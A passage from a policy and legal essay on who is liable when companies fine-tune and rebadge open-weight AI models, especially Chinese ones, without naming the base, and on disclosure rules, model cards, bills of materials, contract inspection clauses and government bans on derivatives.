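Finally, the developer may have no presence in the country. The EU directive lets injured people sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or representative instead, but the AI Act doesn't require developers of most open-source models to appoint a representative. In the United States, the developer can argue that the court has no authority over it. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California couldn't try a claim against a Japanese company that had made the valve in a Taiwanese company's motorcycle tire. The injured rider had already settled, which weakened California's interest in the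 case, but a developer that only uploaded weights to a public site could make a similar argument. Even if the patient wins, they may be unable to collect from a company with no assets in the country.

### What the seller can say, and how secrecy weakens it

In the EU, a seller isn't excused just because the fault came from a supplier, since a product's manufacturer is liable for defective components it has built in. *MacPherson* led to a similar result in American negligence law. Buick had bought the car wheel that collapsed from another company, but the court held that Buick still had a duty to inspect it.

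The directive has a defence meant for companies that are liable only as modifiers, which lets them blame a part of the original product that their changes didn't affect. The seller developed the chatbot and put its name on it, so it is also a manufacturer in the ordinary sense and probably can't use that defence. In American law, a company that sells another's product as its own is liable as if it had made it, though some courts don't apply this rule if the label clearly names the real maker. The seller deleted that name, so it can't use this exception.

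Concealing the base also makes it harder for the seller to defend itself. To show that the base already gave the dangerous answer, the seller has to identify the base and produce its own test results, which means admitting that its advertising was false. If it refuses to hand over relevant evidence that a European court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective, though the seller can try to rebut this. The patient doesn't need to explain how the model works. If the defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely.

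The seller might also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time. Under the directive, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. The defence would fail if a researcher had published a warning about the base model's answers on blood thinners. Germany keeps this defence, but Finland's draft law leaves it out, according to Covington (2025).

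Such a warning is much more damaging to the seller in a negligence case if the seller hid which base model it used. The ministry and its doctors couldn't connect the warning to the chatbot because they didn't know the base model, so only the seller could have acted on it. An American jury might award punitive damages if the seller knew of the danger and ignored it. But if no such warning existed, the false label may have had nothing to do with the injury. A court shouldn't find the seller careless about medicine merely because it lied about where the model came from.

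Hiding the base model can also delay a claim against its developer. The EU's three-year limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, who can be held liable. If a fingerprint test reveals the base model five years after the injury, the injured person may still have time to sue its developer, though the general cutoff is ten years after the product reached the market.

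### False claims of origin when nobody is hurt

A company can break the law by lying about a model's origin even if every answer the model gives is correct. Whether it has depends on what it claimed, who relied on the claim, and whether the truth would have changed their decision.

EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which include its "geographical or commercial origin". It also prohibits misleading omissions. The claim has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision, which is harder to show for a free health chatbot than for a paid product sold on its independence from foreign technology. The ministry's official status wouldn't necessarily exempt its own advertising, since the Court of Justice applied these rules to a German public health insurance fund in 2013.

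In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if all or virtually all of the product is American. The FTC developed that standard for physical goods, but a model pretrained in China would hardly meet it. A slogan that is literally true, such as Rakuten's, is harder to act against. A regulator would have to show that consumers thought it meant the company had done the pretraining, and that who did the pretraining mattered to them.

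Investors have a clearer interest, because a company that can pretrain a model is worth more than one that can only fine-tune somebody else's. American securities law penalizes false statements and half-truths about important facts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence isn't enough for liability under the main antifraud rule. A company that never discusses its model's origin may therefore be safe under that rule, but one that tells investors about "our proprietary model" without mentioning the base model risks liability.

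A false claim of origin could cost a developer the most when it is made to get a public grant. If a program requires domestic pretraining, the developer of a derivative model isn't entitled to the money. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a clinic that used unlicensed staff, the Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact can make a claim false, but only if the fact was material to the government's decision to pay. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered, and they may be the only people who know which base model was used.

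EU law similarly treats intentional false statements made to obtain EU funds as fraud, as well as silence where a specific rule required disclosure. A public buyer can also exclude a bidder that seriously misrepresented facts in a tender. All this depends on the terms of the program or tender. Japan's GENIAC program apparently had no rule against foreign base models, so using one without disclosing it wouldn't by itself have made a participant ineligible.

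The clearest case of an authority acting on a model's origin is South Korea's elimination of Naver Cloud from a contest. But Naver had disclosed its use of outside weights, and the ministry was enforcing the contest's terms, not a law against deception. The closest American precedent concerns Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant for drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors, partly by presenting the product as its own when the deployed version ran on another company's speech recognition. The commission imposed no fine. Presto hid a supplier rather than the model from which its own was derived, but the false impression was much the same.

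No fine, judgment or order to repay a grant has been publicly reported in the disputes over Rakuten AI 3.0, Composer 2, Rio 3.5 or Agentaus 1. An authority somewhere may still have acted on a rebadged model, because investigations are often confidential and a settlement may never name the base model.

### Who should answer

One position is that the seller alone should pay for injuries. The seller chose to use the model for health advice, earned the money and could test the finished product. The base model's developer can't supervise the thousands of strangers who download its weights, and if it had to insure against all of them, it might stop publishing weights or exclude whole countries in its licence. This position works well if the fine-tuning or the choice of use caused the danger.

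It works badly if the base itself was dangerous. Suppose the developer knew its model gave wrong drug advice and published it without a warning, or someone had planted a backdoor in it. A small seller could have tested the model with reasonable care and found nothing. The argument for making the base's developer pay is that only it could have prevented the harm. Liability would also give developers a reason to publish safety results, which most Chinese developers don't do today.

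One argument for holding both the developer and the seller liable is that the patient shouldn't have to work out which company's training produced one sentence. Under the EU's rule, the patient can collect from the seller and leave the companies to divide the cost. This also protects the patient if one of them is bankrupt or out of reach. The drawback is that a rich developer may have to pay for a bankrupt seller's recklessness, although the developer is liable only if its base model was defective.

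On balance, the seller should always answer to the injured person. The base model's developer should answer as well if the dangerous flaw was already in the base model and the developer either supplied it commercially or hid what it knew. Charging for the model matters because a developer that sells a licence can raise its price to cover the risk and ask what the customer plans to build. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility along a chain of companies. This difficulty is partly why some lawmakers want new rules.

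Blame for a false claim of origin is simpler to assign, because the seller made the claim and knew it was false. The base model's developer may be a victim whose name the seller removed. The developer should share the blame only if it helped to deceive people, for example by building a model to order and agreeing to let the customer claim to have built it. A contract that lets a customer use its own brand isn't enough, because the customer could still say which base model it used.

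## Requiring developers and suppliers to disclose the base

A buyer has usually built something on a model by the time it can sue over a false claim of origin. Requiring developers and suppliers to name the base model before the sale would help buyers earlier, and American lawmakers and officials began to discuss such a requirement in 2026.

### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened a joint investigation with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes both letters. The chairmen asked Anysphere about Composer 2 and its Kimi base, and Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Moolenaar warned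 that Chinese developers could pass data they collect from the two companies to the Chinese government. In July the chairmen added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation.

In their report of 20 November, the committees were less worried about the data. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees accepted that running the models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. In April, Moolenaar had written his warning as if the company that trained the weights also operated the system.

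DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It expected to need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. So a company can keep an inventory of its models if it wants to. But neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so an investigator could not have discovered their use of Chinese models by looking for invoices from the developers.

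This is the basis of the committees' first finding, that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but much of that use is hard to track. In the foreword, the chairmen compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that derivatives are much harder to find than equipment because developers can rename a model and build it into other products. They are right, but the three case studies add little evidence for this. Airbnb and DoorDash had already spoken publicly about their Chinese models, and an outside developer had exposed Composer 2's base before the investigation began.

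The report makes 12 recommendations, some under the heading "Know What Is Running". The ones that best fit that heading are a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also reports recommendations for systematic testing of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The federal ban would allow narrow waivers (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

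The chairmen also asked President Trump to help create American alternatives by giving American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and having agencies use the resulting models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Disclosure doesn't give buyers a better model to switch to. In the most recent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

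### The administration's idea and the bills in Congress

Two days before the report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a disclosure rule of its own. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters' three sources described this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without restricting them. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

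Customers would learn very little from a website notice naming the base model. Thomson Reuters uses Qwen but says it has "substantially retrained" the model and runs it on its own infrastructure. Its notice could look the same as one from a company that runs an unmodified copy or sends every question to a server in China.

The plan also seems to put the duty to disclose on the wrong company. If a bank's programmers had used Composer 2 in its first hours, before anyone had identified Kimi as its base, the bank would have been using a Chinese-derived model but would have had nothing to post, because Cursor hadn't told it. A company that uses a model can disclose only what its supplier discloses, so the duty has to begin with whoever chose the base.

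No bill in Congress seems to contain the administration's idea. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, would have the Commerce Department assess leading models from foreign adversaries and publish the results, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). Buyers could use those assessments much as they use the government's tests of GLM-5.2, but only if they knew which base they had bought.

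U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require companies to disclose information about their models, including an overview of the training data, under rules that the Federal Trade Commission would write. It would cover companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or pose significant risks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Airbnb would probably fall outside the bill, because it uses a foundation model but doesn't offer one to others. The bill also exempts fully open-source models, so a rebadger might avoid disclosure by publishing its weights.

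Neither bill is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Disclosing that a model is "based on Qwen" isn't enough, because Qwen models differ in licence, size and behavior. The table shows how a supplier could describe an imaginary banking model, first as vaguely as a typical announcement does and then in enough detail for a buyer to use.

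| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "A leading open-source model" | Qwen3-32B, with the download page, date and file hashes |
| Later changes | "Optimized for banking" | Fine-tuned on 2 billion tokens of banking text, then stored at 8-bit precision |
| Teacher models | "High-quality synthetic data" | 400,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, used in fine-tuning |
| Tokenizer | Nothing | Qwen3's, with 3,000 added tokens |
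| Licence | "Open source" | Apache 2.0 for the base, with its notices; the supplier's own terms for the derivative |
| Tests repeated | "Passed safety evaluation" | Refusals and honesty, on the final 8-bit version in Korean and English; no new cyber test |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a buyer can compare hashes to confirm that the supplier's copy of the base matches the one Alibaba published. A hash of the finished derivative can confirm that the supplier delivered the version it tested. Neither hash shows that the derivative came from the base, so someone has to compare the weights to check that.

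Some of the later changes are easy to verify. If a supplier discloses both parents of a merge, the proportions and the software settings, the buyer can repeat the arithmetic and should get the same file. The buyer can check a conversion to lower precision the same way. Fine-tuning is much harder to reproduce, because it needs the data and a lot of compute, and small differences between machines can change the result.

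The disclosure also has to go back to the first pretrained model. A company that fine-tuned Rakuten AI 3.0 on its release day could have truthfully named that model as its base, and its customers would still not have learned that it was derived from a DeepSeek model.

Any requirement to disclose teacher models needs a limit, because web text contains so many AI-written answers that no developer could list every model behind them. A reasonable rule would cover the models whose outputs the developer deliberately generated or collected for training. For public datasets, suppliers should be allowed to answer "unknown" if they name the datasets.

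### Model cards, the EU's form and bills of materials

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short public documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. On Hugging Face, a card can also include fields that programs can read. One names the base, and another records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a lower-precision copy. A developer can leave these fields blank or fill them in wrongly. Rio 3.5's original card, for example, named Qwen but not Nex.

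Model providers can use the EU's Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, to meet their documentation duties under the AI Act. The form has a line for dependencies, where a provider that has modified an earlier model names that model and its version. It also covers the architecture, licence, training process, data and compute. Providers give this information to authorities and to companies that build on the model, but not to the public. In the AI Act's separate public summary of training content, providers identify any models on the market that supplied synthetic data.

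The form's main weakness is that it doesn't cover most derivatives, because few companies that fine-tune a model pass the one-third threshold and become providers. Many open-source providers are also exempt.

An AI bill of materials extends a list software companies already use to track the code inside their products. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, and CycloneDX can record a component's ancestors and file hashes. A program can search thousands of these lists at once, which is an advantage over model cards. If someone publishes a new attack on DeepSeek V3, a bank could find every affected product in minutes.

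| | Model card | EU documentation form | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Any developer, by choice | Providers under the AI Act | Suppliers, if a buyer or a rule requires it |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Authorities; companies building on the model get part of it | Whoever receives it from the supplier |
| Base model | Has a field, often blank | Asks for name and version | Can record the whole chain |
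| Teacher models | Only if the developer mentions them | Covered in the public training summary | No settled practice |
| Repeated safety tests | Free text | Describes testing, but not test by test | Usually a link to another document |

Of these, a bill of materials is probably best for buyers and a model card is probably best for the public, but neither is reliable by itself. Software that produces a bill of materials often copies details from the model card, so a base missing from the card will be missing from the bill too, even though the bill looks more official.

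### Putting disclosure into a contract

A buyer doesn't have to wait for a law. It can write the disclosure into its purchase contract, starting with a declaration such as this:

> The supplier declares that Schedule A lists every model whose weights it used, directly or through another model, to make the product, and every model whose outputs it deliberately used for training. No other model's weights form part of the product.

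The supplier will probably ask to qualify its disclosure with "to the best of its knowledge". The buyer can accept this for teacher models further up the chain, but should refuse it for the weights. Otherwise, the disclosure would be truthful even if the supplier had never asked where its own base came from, which it can find out more easily than the buyer can.

The declaration is more useful if the buyer can check it. The contract can let an independent examiner compare the weights on the supplier's own servers and give the buyer only the similarity scores, so the weights stay with the supplier. Computing costs are a poor reason to refuse, since comparing weights takes little compute, though very large models take longer. A supplier that claims to have pretrained its model should also show early checkpoints, as Upstage did.

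A dishonest supplier could show the examiner one model and serve customers another. To detect this, the examiner can send the same prompts to the inspected copy and the live service and compare the probabilities of the next tokens. Under the same settings, these should be nearly identical. Rounding can cause small differences, but the most likely token should not differ on many prompts. If the supplier rents the model from another company, it needs the same right of inspection in its own contract, or it can't offer the buyer an inspection.

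The supplier should also give notice before it changes the base, adds a merge or a teacher model, or lowers the precision. Thirty days may be enough for a chatbot that the buyer can easily replace. DoorDash's estimate of six months for one embedded model suggests some buyers need much longer, or a right to keep using the old version. The supplier can make an urgent security fix first and give notice afterward.

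Finally, the contract needs a remedy for a false declaration. The buyer should be able to end the contract, get its money back and recover the cost of new tests and a replacement. The supplier should also cover any licence claim from the base model's developer. A fixed sum for damages is useful because the buyer may struggle to prove a loss if the model worked well, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the harm.

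Suppose that a supplier gains G from a false declaration if nobody discovers it, and loses that gain and pays D if somebody does. With a probability p of discovery, lying is profitable on average if

(1 − p)G > pD

that is, if p is below G/(G + D). If the gain is $400,000 and retesting and replacement would cost $500,000, the break-even probability is 4/9, or about 44 percent. If the buyer relies on chance leaks and has a 25 percent chance of finding out, the supplier gains $175,000 on average by lying. If the right to inspect weights raises the chance to 90 percent, the supplier loses $410,000 on average. The right to inspect is therefore the clause to insist on, especially where a court would limit the payment.

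### Whether a ban on a model reaches its derivatives

On 4 February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal government bodies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. It did so because DeepSeek collects data and a foreign government could demand that data. The order doesn't mention downloaded weights or models that other companies derive from them.

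The order's wording clearly covers DeepSeek's app. Whether it covers DeepSeek V3 on an agency's own server is arguable, because DeepSeek made the weights but receives no data. The order probably doesn't cover a derivative from another developer, because the derivative is that developer's product and the reason for the order doesn't apply to it. The table compares this reading with two broader bans a government could write.

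| Product | Australia's wording | Ban on any model with weights from a DeepSeek release | Ban that adds training on DeepSeek's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| DeepSeek V3 on an agency's server | Arguable | Banned | Banned |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 on an agency's server | Probably allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B | Probably allowed | Banned | Banned |
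| A model pretrained from scratch, then trained on DeepSeek's answers | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A model with only DeepSeek's tokenizer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

So a department using Agentaus 1 might not have broken the order even if the model turned out to have a DeepSeek base. That would be strange if the government also worries about inherited political answers, but the order wasn't written to address that problem. A ban on every model derived from DeepSeek's weights would solve it, but would also exclude an American model that Nvidia built on a DeepSeek release. The government couldn't enforce such a ban against a supplier that hides its model's base unless it could inspect the weights.

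American proposals leave the same gap. The No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using models created by companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. A federal council would keep a list of models from adversary countries and could remove one if there were credible evidence that no adversary controls or influences it, PYMNTS reports. That test would be hard to apply to Composer 2, which an American company created but Moonshot pretrained. Lawyers could dispute whether the pretraining counts as influence.

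A proposed amendment to Florida's SB 482, a bill on state contracts for AI, would screen suppliers by who has a controlling interest in them and where they have their headquarters, not by the base model they use (Florida Senate, 2026). A Florida company that rebadged a Qwen model would pass, while a Chinese-owned company selling a model built on Llama would fail.

A government should therefore decide which risk it wants to control. If it is worried about data, it can restrict who hosts the model and ignore the weights. If it is worried about inherited behavior, it can require suppliers to disclose the base model and test the derivative. It can then reserve a ban on derivatives for flaws that testing can't rule out.

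### Objections to a duty to disclose

Critics of the administration's plan argue, with good reason, that a country label is a poor measure of risk. Some Japanese derivatives of Qwen have lost its political refusals, while an Nvidia model can give answers that lean toward Beijing's views in Simplified Chinese. Country labels would worry buyers about some harmless models and reassure them about others that need testing. Naming the exact base avoids much of this problem, because buyers can look up what researchers have found about that version. The country still matters for a few questions, such as whether the developer will be free to publish the next version abroad, but buyers can easily work it out from the base's name.

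Honest companies can also suffer for disclosing their base. Airbnb said publicly that it used Qwen and received a letter from Congress, which a competitor that kept quiet might have avoided. Naver had also disclosed its outside weights before it lost its place in South Korea's contest. If officials openly intend a rule to "name and shame", a company with a Chinese base has an extra reason to hide it, and the rule will mostly catch companies that were already candid.

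The best reply is to require every commercial supplier to name its base, whether it comes from China, France or the United States. Penalties should be for false statements, not for the choice of base, and a company that corrects its own declaration early should pay little or nothing. Some buyers will still avoid Chinese models, as they are entitled to, and a supplier has no right to win their business by withholding the name of its base.

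In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, warned Washington against restricting open-weight models too early. They also conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Their argument against prohibition is persuasive, since open weights let outsiders find flaws and users keep control of their data, but it doesn't apply to a requirement to disclose the base model.

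The same companies asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying. Distillation is the hardest part of disclosure to get right, because some AI companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A supplier that lists such a company's model as a teacher may give that company evidence for a lawsuit. Many suppliers will leave the teacher out unless they can name it in confidence.

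Trade secrets raise a similar problem, which disclosure rules can address by giving different people different amounts of detail. The public needs to know the base model, its version and its licence. A buyer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can also see the list of changes, the teacher models and the test results. Only the examiner needs access to the weights, and the company can keep its training data and methods secret from all three. There is little reason to keep the name of a published base secret, because outsiders can often discover it, and Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as its base after this became public.

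Hobbyists shouldn't have to produce a bill of materials for a weekend project. They can fill in the base model field on Hugging Face in a few seconds, and the heavier duties can begin when someone sells the model or a public body starts using it.
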